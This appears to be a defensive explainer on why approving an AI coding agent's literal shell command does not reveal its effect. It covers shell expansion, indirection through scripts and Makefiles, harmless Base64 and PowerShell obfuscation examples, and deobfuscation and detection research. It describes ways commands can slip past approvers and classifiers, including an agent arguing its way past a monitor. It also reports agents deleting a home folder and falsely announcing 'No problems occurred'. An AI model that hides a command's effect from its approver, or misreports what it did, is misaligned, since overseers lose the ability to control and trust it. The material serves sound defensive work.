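# Why showing an AI agent's exact command does not show what it will do

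## What does an approval prompt show, and what happens after you approve it?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that act on a computer. Someone types a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs programs until the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, finds the tool requests in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model, sometimes hundreds of times in a session.

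One of those tools is the shell, a program such as bash on Linux or PowerShell on Windows that reads a typed command, works out what it refers to and starts other programs. It is the broadest tool an agent has and the hardest to check in advance. A request to edit a file shows what will change, but a shell command often contains little more than the name of a program to start. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe the shell as "the tool whose text reveals least about its effect". A wrong command can delete work or send a password to a stranger, so most harnesses pause before running one and show an approval prompt, which asks for permission.

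Suppose a user types "Copy my notes into the backup folder", and the agent proposes this:

```
cp $NOTES/*.md backup/
```

`cp` is the standard program for copying files. `$NOTES` is a variable, a name that stands for some stored text, here the location of a folder. `*.md` is a wildcard that stands for every file name ending in `.md`. The whole line is the literal command, the exact text that the harness will pass to the shell.

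Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows an example approval prompt for running a project's tests. The prompt is titled "Bash command" and shows a short description from the agent ("Run the test suite"), followed by the literal command (`npm test`). The user can accept once, accept and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, switch to automatic review, or refuse.

The approver is whatever answers the prompt, and it need not be a person. Claude Code runs a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without asking. A model can also decide. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans have by default sent each action to a classifier instead of the user since 14 August 2026. Rules and classifiers also work mainly from the command's text, so replacing the person does not by itself give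 the approver more information about the command's effect, meaning the files, processes, secrets and network traffic it will touch.

### Why show the exact text at all?

The agent's description is easier to read than the command, and it would be enough for many users if they could rely on it. But the same model wrote both, and nothing requires the description to be complete. "Copy notes to the backup folder" could just as naturally describe a command that copies the notes and then deletes the originals. The literal command can't leave out the deletion in this way, because an approver who reads all of it sees the same characters the shell receives.

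Anthropic applied this reasoning when it built its classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the harness removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of tool calls and the output of earlier tools, and gives the classifier only the user's messages and the calls themselves. Anthropic worried that an agent could argue its way past the classifier, for instance by asserting that the user had already implicitly approved the action. When the engineers left the agent's messages and the tool output in, the classifier did worse on their collection of real overeager actions. I would treat that result cautiously because the published collection holds only 52 actions, the test added both kinds of text at once, and Anthropic itself suggests that the shorter transcript is part of the explanation. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked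 things that users had plainly asked for.

A log of exact commands also lets an investigator later see what the shell received, which a log of captions does not. Claude Code users can attach a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call, to inspect the full command with their own logic. They can also write standing rules that match the command text, though Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the usual way of writing a command and is not a security boundary around the program.

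The command text can still be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Codex prompt for a request to replace one word in one file. The proposed line tested whether the file existed, made the replacement, then searched the file for both the old word and the new one. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, which would have given the agent a much wider permission than this edit needed. For lines like this, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a shortcut, Ctrl+E, that generates an explanation of a command and its risk without running it. The explanation helps with syntax, but the user is then relying partly on generated wording again, so the literal command should stay beside it.

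### From text to effect

After approval the text goes through several changes before any file does. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the bash manual, lists seven steps: the shell reads the input, splits it into words, parses it, expands it, sets up redirections, executes the result and, usually, waits for an exit status. Ramey, in *The Bourne-Again Shell*, compares the process to a pipeline in which each stage transforms what the previous one passed on. He maintains bash, so this is a description from the inside. The approver sees what goes into the pipeline. For the notes command, the later stages might look like this:

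```
cp $NOTES/*.md backup/
    the approved text
cp /home/ana/notes/*.md backup/
    after the variable
cp /home/ana/notes/mon.md /home/ana/notes/tue.md backup/
    after the wildcard
/usr/bin/cp, with those same three arguments
    after the lookup of the name
```

**Splitting and parsing.** The shell breaks the line into three words and takes the first, `cp`, as the command name. If the user has defined `cp` as an alias (a shorthand for other text), the shell substitutes that text. A common alias turns `cp` into `cp -i`, which asks before overwriting anything. The prompt doesn't show whether an alias exists or whether the harness started the shell in a way that makes it apply.

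**Expansion.** Next the shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with matching file names. Under The Open Group's POSIX standard for Unix shells, the shell substitutes variables first, then splits the results into words, then matches wildcards against files. The same approved text can therefore act on different files depending on the value of `NOTES`. If `NOTES` holds `/home/ana/my notes`, the space splits the path in two, and `cp` receives `/home/ana/my` as one item and looks for the rest in a folder called `notes` inside the agent's working directory. If `NOTES` is empty, the pattern becomes `/*.md` and matches files at the top of the file system.

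Expansion can also start programs. When a command contains `$(...)`, the shell runs whatever is inside the brackets and inserts the output into the line before starting the program named at the front. A wildcard can also match a file whose name looks like an option, and the program may treat it as one. According to its documentation, Claude Code asks for approval of some commands that would otherwise count as read-only for this reason.

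The notes command does not redirect its output. If it ended in `> copied.txt`, the shell would open that file for the output and empty it before starting `cp`. The prompt would show the file's name, but not whether the file already existed or what it contained.

Bash still has to find the code that `cp` refers to. It checks for a function of that name, then for a builtin, a command that is part of bash itself. If it finds neither, it searches the folders listed in a variable called `PATH` and remembers the location for next time. A name that contains a slash skips the search. On most machines `cp` runs the standard copying program, but the name shown in the prompt isn't enough to confirm that.

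**Starting the program.** Bash then creates a new process, which Ramey describes as running in a near duplicate of the shell's own environment. The program receives the final arguments and the variables that the shell passes on, and developers often keep access keys in those variables. `cp` doesn't need the keys, but another program could read them even if the approved command doesn't mention them.

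The shell now mostly waits while the program runs. `cp` reads two files and writes two copies, overwriting any older `mon.md` in `backup/`. If `backup/` is a link to a shared drive, or a folder that another program uploads to a server, the notes have now left the machine, even though the command didn't mention a network. With other programs, the command leaves far more undetermined. Git, which keeps a project's history, can run its own hooks, which are scripts stored with the project. Claude Code therefore asks before running a command that moves into a different folder and then runs git there.

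Finally the shell collects an exit status, which by convention is zero when the program reports success. `cp` returns zero whether or not it overwrote anything, and it normally prints nothing, so the agent may learn nothing from the result about what the command changed. Zhong and colleagues collected one case in which an agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

A careful approver can close part of this gap. Among the questions that the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* suggests asking before approval are which exact files, account or host a command touches, and whether its target is resolved or depends on a broad wildcard. For the notes command the text settles the second question (the target is unresolved) and leaves the first open. Putting `echo` in front makes the shell print the expanded line instead of copying anything:

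```
echo cp $NOTES/*.md backup/
```

The preview shows the file names, but not which `cp` will run or what is already in `backup/`. Any `$(...)` in the line would still execute during the preview. The machine's state can also change between the preview and the real run.

### Obfuscation and indirection

There are two quite different ways for a command's text to fall short of its effect. Each of these three lines prints today's date, provided that the file `today.sh` contains the single word `date`:

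```
date
echo ZGF0ZQ== | base64 -d | sh
./today.sh
```

The second line uses obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is hard to read. `ZGF0ZQ==` is the word `date` in base64, an encoding that represents data with a limited set of ordinary characters. The line decodes it and passes the result to a new shell. The third line is easy to read, but it uses indirection, so what it does depends on the contents of a file that the prompt does not display. The code that finally runs, called the payload, is `date` in every case.

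Obfuscation usually leaves traces in the text. The line has to contain the payload or instructions for rebuilding it, so it tends to include a strange string, a decoder, or a shell started for no obvious reason. An approver who has no idea what the second line does can still see that it contains something unreadable, which is enough reason to refuse it or to decode it before deciding.

With indirection, the prompt often shows no sign that a command's effect has changed. If someone replaces the contents of `today.sh`, the command `./today.sh` stays the same. Wu and colleagues give a realistic example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program takes its instructions from a project file called a Makefile. In one workspace, the `clean` instruction deletes only `build/`. In the other, it deletes the source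 code and the project's history. The request and the command are identical in both, so an approver cannot tell from them which workspace this is.

Standing permissions make this worse. When a Claude Code user approves `npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule allowing commands that begin with `npm test`. Anthropic's documentation says the rule carries over to future sessions in the same repository. Because the rule matches the command's text, it still allows the command after the project's test script changes.

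Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the real-world impact of an action, so if the agent writes a payload to a file and then runs the file, the classifier is supposed to assess the payload. It can do this because its input includes the call that wrote the file. A script that was in the project before the session began is harder to assess. Even if the agent has read the script, the contents came back as tool output, which the harness, as Anthropic describes it, strips out to keep hostile text from reaching the classifier. The classifier therefore doesn't receive the code that determines what the command does.

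The two mechanisms can combine, for example when a readable command starts a script whose contents are encoded. The boundary between them is also sometimes a little unclear. `$NOTES` is a mild form of indirection, since the reader can at least see that a value is missing.

### No one has to be hiding anything

An agent can take a dangerous action without an attacker being involved, although much of the research on hidden commands assumes one. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take such an action. In two of them, the agent goes further than the user wanted or misjudges how far an action reaches, with no hostile party or aim. In the second case, the agent might mistake a shared resource for one that exists only for testing, and propose a legible command because of that mistake.

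Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They counted an action that did not match the user's intent as a cause in 130 reports, and planted instructions in 21. People chose to publish these reports, so the counts are weak evidence of how often either happens in ordinary use, but plain error is clearly a large part of the record. In one report, the agent set out to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands an unquoted tilde at the start of a word to the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead. An experienced reader could have caught this particular mistake by reading the command.

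The same study also found 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. An agent that has not opened `setup.py` knows little more than the user about what the command will do. It can propose the command because the name fits the task, and sincerely but wrongly describe it as setting up the project.

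## How does encoding hide a command, and can the original be recovered?

Unlike `python3 setup.py`, an encoded command includes its payload in the approval prompt, but the approver can't read it. In principle, this makes the payload easier to recover, because a program can often decode it without knowing anything else about the machine. Most research on decoding comes from PowerShell malware analysis. The tools developed there remove a single layer of encoding fairly easily but do much worse on scripts that mix several techniques.

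### Base64 by hand

Base64 writes any data with 64 characters: the capital letters, the small letters, the digits, `+` and `/`. A computer stores each plain English character as one byte, which is eight bits. Base64 splits those bits into groups of six, because six bits can hold exactly 64 values, and writes one character for each group. Three bytes contain 24 bits, so they become four characters.

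For the command `echo hello`, which prints the word "hello", the first three letters work out like this:

```
e         c         h
01100101  01100011  01101000      eight bits per letter
011001  010110  001101  101000    the same bits, in sixes
25      22      13      40        as numbers
Z       W       N       o         as Base64 characters
```

The numbers are positions in a fixed list that has `A` at 0, `a` at 26, `0` at 52, and `+` and `/` at the end. The next three characters of the command (`o`, a space and `h`) become `byBo`, and `ell` becomes `ZWxs`. That leaves one `o`. Its eight bits fill one group of six and part of another, so the encoder adds four zeros to get `bw`, then two equals signs to make a group of four characters. The result is `ZWNobyBoZWxsbw==`.

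Decoding runs the same steps backwards. Encryption would require a key, but Base64 has no key, so anyone who has the string also has the command. On Linux this line recovers it:

```
echo ZWNobyBoZWxsbw== | base64 -d
```

The line prints `echo hello` but does not run it, because nothing passes the output to a shell. So if a line ends in `| base64 -d | sh`, an approver can usually remove the `| sh` and read the decoded text first, as long as the rest of the line only prints and decodes.

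### Encoded commands in ordinary automation

PowerShell accepts Base64-encoded commands through its `-EncodedCommand` option. According to Microsoft, the option exists for commands with complicated quotation marks or curly braces. Such a command may pass through several programs before it reaches PowerShell, and each can interpret the quotation marks as part of its own syntax. The Base64 version contains no quotation marks or braces, so it arrives intact. Microsoft's *PowerShell –EncodedCommand and Round-Trips* uses a harmless example, a `dir` command that lists a folder with a space in its name.

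PowerShell expects the text in UTF-16LE, a format that stores each of these characters as two bytes, the second of which is zero. `echo hello` therefore becomes a longer string than before:

```
ZQBjAGgAbwAgAGgAZQBsAGwAbwA=
```

The zero bytes produce the many capital `A`s. If someone decodes the string as ordinary text, they also leave an invisible character after every letter, so a simple search for a word such as `echo` can fail.

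PowerShell sometimes does the encoding itself. In a PowerShell team post, Microsoft (2006) showed this happening when a user starts a second PowerShell and gives it a block of code in curly braces. The user typed the readable code `[Environment]::CommandLine`, and PowerShell launched the new process with the `-encodedCommand` option and a Base64 string. A log of started programs can therefore contain encoded commands that the user did not choose to encode.

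Security companies know that encoded commands are often legitimate. Splunk's *Malicious PowerShell Process*, a published rule for finding encoded commands in logs, comes with a warning to expect false positives from legitimate scripts, system administrators and applications. Babinski (2022), in *PowerShell -encodedcommand Switch*, gave a similar rule a high severity rating but listed Windows Config Manager, which companies use to manage their computers, as a known harmless source of matches.

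An encoded command in an approval prompt is weak evidence of bad intent, because an agent could encode a command for the same reason an administrator does, to get complicated quotation marks through several programs. The harness could easily decode the argument and print the result below the literal command. If it doesn't, the approver can refuse and ask for the command in plain text.

### Kinds of obfuscation, and why they stack

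Base64 is only one way of making a command unreadable. PowerShell allows many others because a script can build a string of text while it is running and then execute it as code with the built-in command `Invoke-Expression`. In *Effective and Light-Weight Deobfuscation and Semantic-Aware Attack Detection for PowerShell Scripts*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain that an obfuscated script first calculates some strings, then turns them into code and executes it. Any reversible calculation can serve for the first step, so no list of obfuscation methods can be complete.

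Researchers group the methods into a few families. String manipulation splits names and addresses into pieces, or changes their order, and reassembles them at run time. Encoding replaces the text with another representation, such as Base64, hexadecimal or binary digits. Compression shrinks the script into data that is unreadable until unpacked. Cosmetic changes, such as random capitals and extra spaces, make no difference to PowerShell but make the command harder to read or to find with a simple text search.

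Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PowerPeeler*, counted 18 well-known methods of hiding a command. These include encryption, but only where the script contains its own key. Such encryption offers no more secrecy than Base64, since anyone who has the script can undo it.

The families of obfuscation can be combined because an obfuscated script is still a script, and someone can obfuscate it again. Ugarte, Maiorca and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *PowerDrive* by applying string manipulation, then binary encoding, then compression to a single line. To read the result, an analyst has to undo these steps in reverse order. Decoding one layer may therefore reveal only another decoder and another unreadable string. An approver who has decoded a command once should check whether the result is readable or needs decoding again.

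### PowerDrive: print the code instead of running it

Ugarte and colleagues built PowerDrive to let a script do its own decoding. PowerShell lets a user replace built-in commands, so PowerDrive replaces `Invoke-Expression` with a version that prints the string it receives. When the script runs, its decoded text appears on the screen instead of being executed.

PowerDrive first uses text patterns to identify which kind of obfuscation layer the script has. It joins commands that run over several lines, removes stray characters and stops if the script has syntax errors. It then removes the layer, using the replaced command for encoding and compression and a set of patterns for string manipulation. If the output still looks obfuscated, PowerDrive repeats the process. When it can remove nothing more, it executes the recovered script to collect any further files the script downloads. This last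 step is useful to a malware analyst on an isolated machine, but because it runs the script, the whole tool can't be used as a preview before approval.

Ugarte and colleagues began with 5,079 malicious scripts: 4,079 from a public 2017 collection and 1,000 from malicious Office documents discovered in the second half of 2018. They set aside 284 scripts that did not work and could not analyse another 186. They report analysing 4,642 scripts, although the subtraction gives 4,609. With either number, PowerDrive handled a little over 96% of the working scripts. That rate counts the scripts it could process, and the evaluation did not compare the output with the attackers' original code.

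These scripts were also simpler than the demonstration. About 5% had no obfuscation, and all but one of the rest had a single layer. Of the single-layer scripts, 89% used encoding, mostly Base64, and 11% used string manipulation. Decoding one layer would therefore have exposed the text of roughly 84% of the scripts the team analysed. Ugarte and colleagues suggest that attackers used ready-made tools and did not need anything more complicated to avoid detection at the time.

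The PowerDrive study found no compressed scripts, but I would give this result little weight, because the 186 failures included scripts compressed with gzip, which PowerDrive did not support. Other failures involved variants of string manipulation that its patterns missed, or data that the script fetched from the internet. PowerDrive also could not follow a variable's value through a script, or handle code that called the underlying .NET library directly.

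### The subtree method: find the part that can be recovered

Text patterns work only for the tricks that their author thought of. Li, Chen and colleagues looked for a method that would not need a rule for each one. They used the syntax tree, the script's text parsed into nested parts. This harmless line shows why the nesting matters:

```
Write-Host ('hel' + 'lo')
```

`Write-Host` prints text on the screen. The whole command is at the top of the tree, the expression in brackets is below it, and the two strings are at the bottom. If a tool runs only the expression in brackets, it gets the string `hello`, which it can substitute for the expression in the script. If it runs the whole line, it prints "hello" and gets no string to substitute. If the line used a command that deletes files instead of `Write-Host`, running the whole line would delete them. The tool has to find the part of the tree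 that calculates the hidden text and run only that part.

The subtree method does this in five stages. It parses the script into a tree and collects the parts that can pass recovered text to the rest of the program, which are pipelines (single commands or chains of commands) and variable assignments. A classifier then picks out the parts that look obfuscated. The tool runs each of these in a PowerShell session, starting with the innermost. If the result is a string, the tool parses it and inserts it into the tree, where it may expose another obfuscated part. Otherwise, the tool leaves the part unchanged and tries a larger one that contains it. Once no obfuscated parts remain, a final stage removes leftover brackets and similar clutter, and the example becomes `Write-Host hello`.

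Li, Chen and colleagues collected 2,342 harmless scripts from GitHub and 4,141 malicious ones from security blogs, reports and public attack toolkits. To test recovery, they obfuscated scripts whose original text they had, then compared their syntax trees with the originals before and after applying the subtree method. Average similarity rose from 0.5% to about 80%. PSDEM, an older pattern-based tool, did about as well on string manipulation but recovered almost nothing from the two encodings it had no rules for. The subtree method took less than half a second per script on average, fast enough to run while a person waits.

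The 80% is the average similarity between the original and recovered scripts, not the share of scripts that the method recovered. Similarity is twice the number of nodes that the two scripts' trees share, divided by the total number of nodes in both. If each script has 50 nodes and they share 40, they score 80%. The difference may be harmless, such as an extra variable that the obfuscator introduced, or it may be the one argument that an approver needed to see. The team measured recovery on obfuscated scripts from the classifier's training set, and most of their samples had only one layer, so the score is probably somewhat higher than it would be on other scripts. Deobfuscation still raised Windows Defender's average detection rate on the obfuscated malicious scripts from 0.3% to 75%.

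The method can't recover a payload whose key exists only on a particular machine, or is online only at a particular time. Li, Chen and colleagues also left out logical obfuscation, which disguises the order of a program's steps instead of hiding its text.

The recovery stage runs parts of an untrusted script, although they call the approach mostly static, meaning that it analyzes code without running it. Li, Zhang and colleagues later found that when the tool had a network connection, it also ran the code that their test script downloaded.

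### PowerPeeler: record the values as the script runs

A script may hide an address by changing each of its characters in a loop. Recovering the address requires the value of every variable on each pass. Tools that run isolated parts of a script tend to lose these values. Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by modifying PowerShell to record what each expression produces as the entire script runs.

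PowerShell normally parses a script into a syntax tree and compiles the tree into a list of small instructions. PowerPeeler records which part of the tree each instruction came from. As the script runs, PowerPeeler stores each result, converts it to text, and replaces the expression that produced it with that text. If an expression inside a loop gives different results on different passes, PowerPeeler leaves it unchanged, since no single value would be correct.

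PowerPeeler needs some precautions because it runs the script. In the tests on real malware, it blocked commands that download files or restart the computer. A blocked or failed instruction returned a placeholder, and so did any later calculation that depended on it. PowerPeeler left those expressions unchanged, so the recovered script did not contain an invented value in place of a missing download. It also broke out of infinite loops, which some malware uses to delay analysis. Li, Zhang and colleagues still ran every sample in a separate virtual machine and restored it to a clean state afterwards.

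To measure correctness, they took 100 readable scripts, half of them malicious, and obfuscated 80 of them twice and the other 20 three times. They then checked by hand whether each tool had recovered what the original script was meant to do. They compared PowerDrive, the subtree method, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and three other tools. Two of those three, PSDecode and PowerDecode, mostly match patterns. The third, Invoke-Deobfuscation, also follows variables through the syntax tree.

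| Tool | Valid results out of 100 | Correct results out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPeeler | 100 | 95 |
| Invoke-Deobfuscation | 92 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 17 |
| Subtree method | 87 | 15 |
| PowerDecode | 56 | 4 |
| PSDecode | 50 | 2 |
| PowerDrive | 11 | 0 |

PowerDrive scored zero here after scoring 96% earlier, but the two tests measured different things. Ugarte and colleagues counted the scripts that their tool could process, and nearly all of those had one layer. In this test, every script had at least two, and the output had to be right. PowerDrive also joined all the lines of a script into one, which usually broke the syntax. The subtree method often converted results to text in a way that changed their meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed both PowerPeeler and this test, so a margin this large would be more convincing if an independent group had measured it.

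Some of PowerPeeler's five errors came from code that never ran during the analysis, and others came from replacing too much. In one case, a script wrote the number 1 to a file, and PowerPeeler replaced the whole line with `1`. The recovered script was valid and readable, but it no longer showed that the original created a file, so a reader who relied on it to approve the command would have missed that effect.

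For a larger test, Li, Zhang and colleagues gathered 1,736,669 malicious PowerShell samples from 2023, most of them from a security company. Removing duplicates and keeping only suitable obfuscated samples left 4,264 script files and 381 command lines. PowerPeeler produced valid results for 3,421 of the script files within a two-minute limit. In 97.1% of these, the recovered script made the same sequence of important system calls as the obfuscated one. If the script files that crashed, ran out of time or gave invalid results are also counted, the figure falls to about 78%.

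PowerPeeler did better on the command lines, which are closer to what an approval prompt shows. It returned valid results for 374 of the 381, and 99.7% of those passed the same check. The researchers found 26 internet addresses, file paths and Windows registry keys in the original command lines, and 433 in PowerPeeler's output. So an approver who saw only the original commands would have missed most of the places they contacted or changed.

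PowerPeeler cannot recover hidden text from code that does not run during the analysis, such as a branch that runs only on Fridays in a script analysed on a Monday. Li, Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by passing PowerPeeler's output to Invoke-Deobfuscation, which can examine code that the run did not reach. On 2,346 scripts that both tools handled correctly, this raised the number of recovered addresses, paths and registry keys by 12%. In 100 samples they checked by hand, most of the additional web addresses came from error-handling code that had not run.

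The team excluded scripts that need an external key, which the subtree method could not recover either. Combining tools is still normal practice. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) describes a dataset whose scripts went through two tools, a process that resolved patterns PowerDecode had left in place.

### Can a language model do the decoding?

GPT-4's 17 correct results come from a late-2023 preview version, so they don't show what current models can do, but the way it failed is still useful to know. It handled random capitals and aliases well, gave variables descriptive names and added comments that explained the code. It had trouble with multiple layers, sometimes gave different answers to the same request, and cut long passages even though the prompt told it not to. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this trouble to the model having to infer the result of each calculation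 from the text without executing anything.

Newer research has mostly looked at other kinds of code. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) treats recovering assembly code, the low-level instructions of a processor, as a form of translation. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests models on code reconstructed from compiled programs. One test used code with added misleading branches. With Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model, the score for lexical consistency rose from 33% to 49%, while the score for preserving the code's meaning rose only from 71% to 73%. In that test, cleaner-looking output was a poor guide to how well the model had preserved the program's meaning.

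*Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) reports more encouraging results for programs in C and in LLVM-IR, a form of code that compilers use internally. These programs contained opaque predicates, conditions that look uncertain but always give the same result. Models removed more of the false branches when the prompt briefly explained why such a condition is always true or always false. All the models still invented some details, and they did worse as the number of false branches or layers increased.

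None of these three studies tested shell commands, so it is unclear how well a current model would recover a heavily obfuscated PowerShell script. Plain Base64 can be decoded without a model. A decoder gives the exact text every time, and a model can then explain it. If a model guesses the command wrong, the approver may be worse off than with the unreadable string, because a plausible false answer gives them a reason to approve it.

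### What Windows can scan at run time

Antimalware software on Windows can sometimes scan an encoded script without decoding it itself. Microsoft announced the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) in 2015 and built it into Windows 10. Before PowerShell runs a piece of code, it uses AMSI to pass the text to the machine's antimalware program. If an encoded script decodes its payload and gives the result to `Invoke-Expression`, the scanner receives the decoded text. If a script has several such layers, the scanner receives the code from each one, and the later pieces are easier to read.

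AMSI also helps with indirection. When someone runs `powershell.exe -file ./script.ps1`, a command-line log records only that command, but AMSI passes on the contents of `script.ps1`. The same applies when a command takes its code from an environment variable. *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings* (Hendler, Kels and Rubin, 2019) compared the two sources over one week at a large antimalware company. There were about 374 million AMSI events and 177 million command lines, since a single command line can cause PowerShell to run many pieces of code. More than 8% of the AMSI events contained at least 16,000 characters of code, compared with fewer than 0.0008% of the command lines. The word `function`, which introduces a reusable block of code, appeared in almost 39% of the AMSI events and 0.14% of the command lines.

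Most of that code was ordinary company software, so the figures show how much PowerShell activity a command line leaves out, whether or not anyone tried to hide it. They are a fair measure of what an approver misses by reading only the command that starts a PowerShell script. AMSI can't put the missing code into the approval prompt because PowerShell sends AMSI the code just before running it, after the approver has said yes. The scanner can still block the payload then, but earlier parts of the script may already have run.

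AMSI does not decode everything. Hendler and colleagues note that some expressions become plain text only during execution, after the scanner has received them. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested Microsoft Defender on ten obfuscated versions of a malicious script. Defender missed all ten through the normal interface but caught all ten when it also received the values that PowerPeeler had recorded. Attackers also try to switch AMSI off, as Hendler and colleagues saw in their data, but several antimalware products treat the attempt itself as a sign of malicious activity.

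Administrators can keep similar information with script block logging, which records the code that PowerShell processes. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend it because ordinary logs miss scripts that a first command downloads and runs. Ugarte and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that most PowerShell logging was off by default, so the record an investigator needs may not exist. AMSI is part of Windows, so an agent that runs bash on Linux does not have it.

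## How well do detectors recognise obfuscated commands?

AMSI passes decoded code to a scanner only once a command is running. A detector that works from the command's text could run earlier and warn the approver about a suspicious command before they answer the request. Researchers have published such detectors since 2017, nearly all of them for Windows. They do very well on their own test sets, but almost all commands in real use are ordinary, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

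### Why a list of known strings falls short

The simplest detector searches for signatures, which are text or patterns from earlier attacks. Bohannon and Holmes observed in *Revoke-Obfuscation* (2017) that most detection of malicious PowerShell worked this way. They argued that signatures can't keep up, because PowerShell allows too many ways to write the same command.

This harmless line gives a sense of the numbers:

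```
Write-Host 'hello'
```

PowerShell ignores capitals in command names, so someone can write the nine letters of `Write-Host` in 2⁹, or 512, ways. The word `hello` must stay lowercase, but a script can split it at any combination of four places and rejoin the pieces, which gives 2⁴, or 16, versions. Together, these changes give 8,192 lines that all print "hello", not counting extra spaces, different quotation marks or encodings.

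A case-insensitive search removes the factor of 512. But each such fix handles only one kind of variation, and whoever writes the signature has to anticipate it. A looser pattern matches more variants but also more ordinary commands. `Invoke-Expression` is common in malicious scripts, but Bohannon and Holmes warn that it is also popular in harmless ones.

### Revoke-Obfuscation

One approach is to treat obfuscation itself as suspicious. Obfuscated code looks very unlike the code people normally write, so a program might recognise it without determining what it does.

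They began by counting letters. In a small early comparison, the four most common letters made up 24% of one obfuscated script and at least 35% of each normal one. A later version used the frequency of every letter and compared the whole list with the average for PoshCode, a site where people share scripts. The comparison used cosine similarity, which treats each list of frequencies as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

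```
similarity = (a1*b1 + a2*b2 + ...) / (length of a * length of b)
```

Suppose we count only `e`, `t` and `+`, and the average script contains them in the ratio 6:3:1. A script with a ratio of 5:4:1 scores 0.98, while one that joins many short strings, with a ratio of 1:1:6, scores 0.36. In informal tests, 0.8 seemed a reasonable threshold below which to inspect a script more closely.

Bohannon and Holmes could not tell how many obfuscated scripts scored above 0.8, because nobody had labelled the scripts. PoshCode's users also copied and modified each other's work, so the collection had little variety. The two researchers therefore downloaded about 408,000 PowerShell files. Roughly 384,000 came from GitHub projects, 17,500 from Microsoft's PowerShell Gallery, and the rest from PoshCode and two smaller sources.

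They reviewed about 7,000 of these files by hand. To get enough obfuscated examples, they generated another 4,188 by running scripts from the collection through three obfuscation tools. They also added 383 entries from a contest for deceptive PowerShell. The labelled set contained 5,674 clean files and 5,590 obfuscated ones.

The letter-counting method had a precision of 89%, meaning that 89% of the scripts it flagged really were obfuscated. Its recall was only 37%, so it missed almost two thirds of the obfuscated scripts. The researchers also noted that an attacker could defeat a check on character frequencies with little effort.

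#### What the syntax tree adds

Character counts do not distinguish between different uses of the same character. The plus signs in `Write-Host 'C++'` are part of some text, but the one in `Write-Host ('hel' + 'lo')` joins two strings, so only the second command has a joining operator in its syntax tree. Bohannon and Holmes used PowerShell's built-in parser, which builds this tree, to calculate 4,098 features of each script. These include how often each type of node and operator occurs, how large the lists are, and the length, spacing, capitals and randomness of the text within each type of node. A strange variable name can then stand out even if the script as a whole has normal character frequencies.

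The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

```
z = w1*x1 + w2*x2 + ... + w4098*x4098
score = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

A score near 1 means the script is probably obfuscated. To find the weights, a program scores labelled scripts, measures the error, and adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. It repeats this thousands of times. Bohannon and Holmes trained the classifier on a random 80% of the labelled data and tested it on the other 20%.

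The new classifier had an accuracy of 96% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95%. The letter-counting method's F1, calculated from its precision and recall, was about 52%. According to Bohannon and Holmes, the new classifier missed a tenth as many obfuscated scripts as the letter-counting method and produced half as many false alarms. If both methods were tested on the same scripts, this implies that the new classifier had a recall of about 94% and a precision of about 98%.

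These numbers mostly show that the classifier recognises the output of particular tools. Three tools generated about three quarters of the obfuscated examples, and Bohannon had written two of the three. Because the scripts were split at random, the test scripts came from the same tools as the training scripts. The target is realistic, since criminals were already using two of the tools in real malware, but the results don't show how well the classifier does on obfuscation written by hand.

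In SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 1* (2022), a researcher at the security company describes rereading about 10,000 scripts in the labelled data and finding duplicates, log files, and programs in Python and other languages. About 31% of the features had the same value in every script, so they could not help classify the scripts. The researcher still called the original work groundbreaking and blamed most of the labelling errors on the difficulty of building such a large collection by hand.

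Bohannon and Holmes also trained a broader version for investigating a suspected break-in, when it makes sense to check anything unusual. It found nearly 90% of the scripts that a person might consider odd, with a false-positive rate of 5%. An investigator may accept that rate, but at an approval prompt it would mean a warning on one in twenty ordinary commands.

### Detecting harm directly

Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2018), in *Detecting Malicious PowerShell Commands using Deep Neural Networks*, trained detectors to judge whether a command was malicious, whether or not it was obfuscated. They collected 60,098 distinct clean commands from machines on Microsoft's corporate network that had shown no sign of infection in the previous thirty days. They obtained 5,819 malicious commands by running known malware on isolated machines. Microsoft's security experts contributed another 471, which the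 team kept for the final test.

Before training, the researchers decoded every command that used the `-EncodedCommand` option, because the Base64 text was useless for detection. They also replaced digits with asterisks and removed near-duplicates, so that nearly identical commands would not appear in both the training and test data.

Their best detector combined two methods. The older one counts sequences of three characters and feeds the counts to a logistic regression. The other is a neural network that takes the first 1,024 characters of the command, each as a column of 62 numbers. The first 61 numbers identify the character, and the last marks whether it is a capital letter. Filters slide along the command three characters at a time and respond to patterns learned in training. If either method gives a score of at least 0.99, the detector uses the higher score. Otherwise it averages the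 two.

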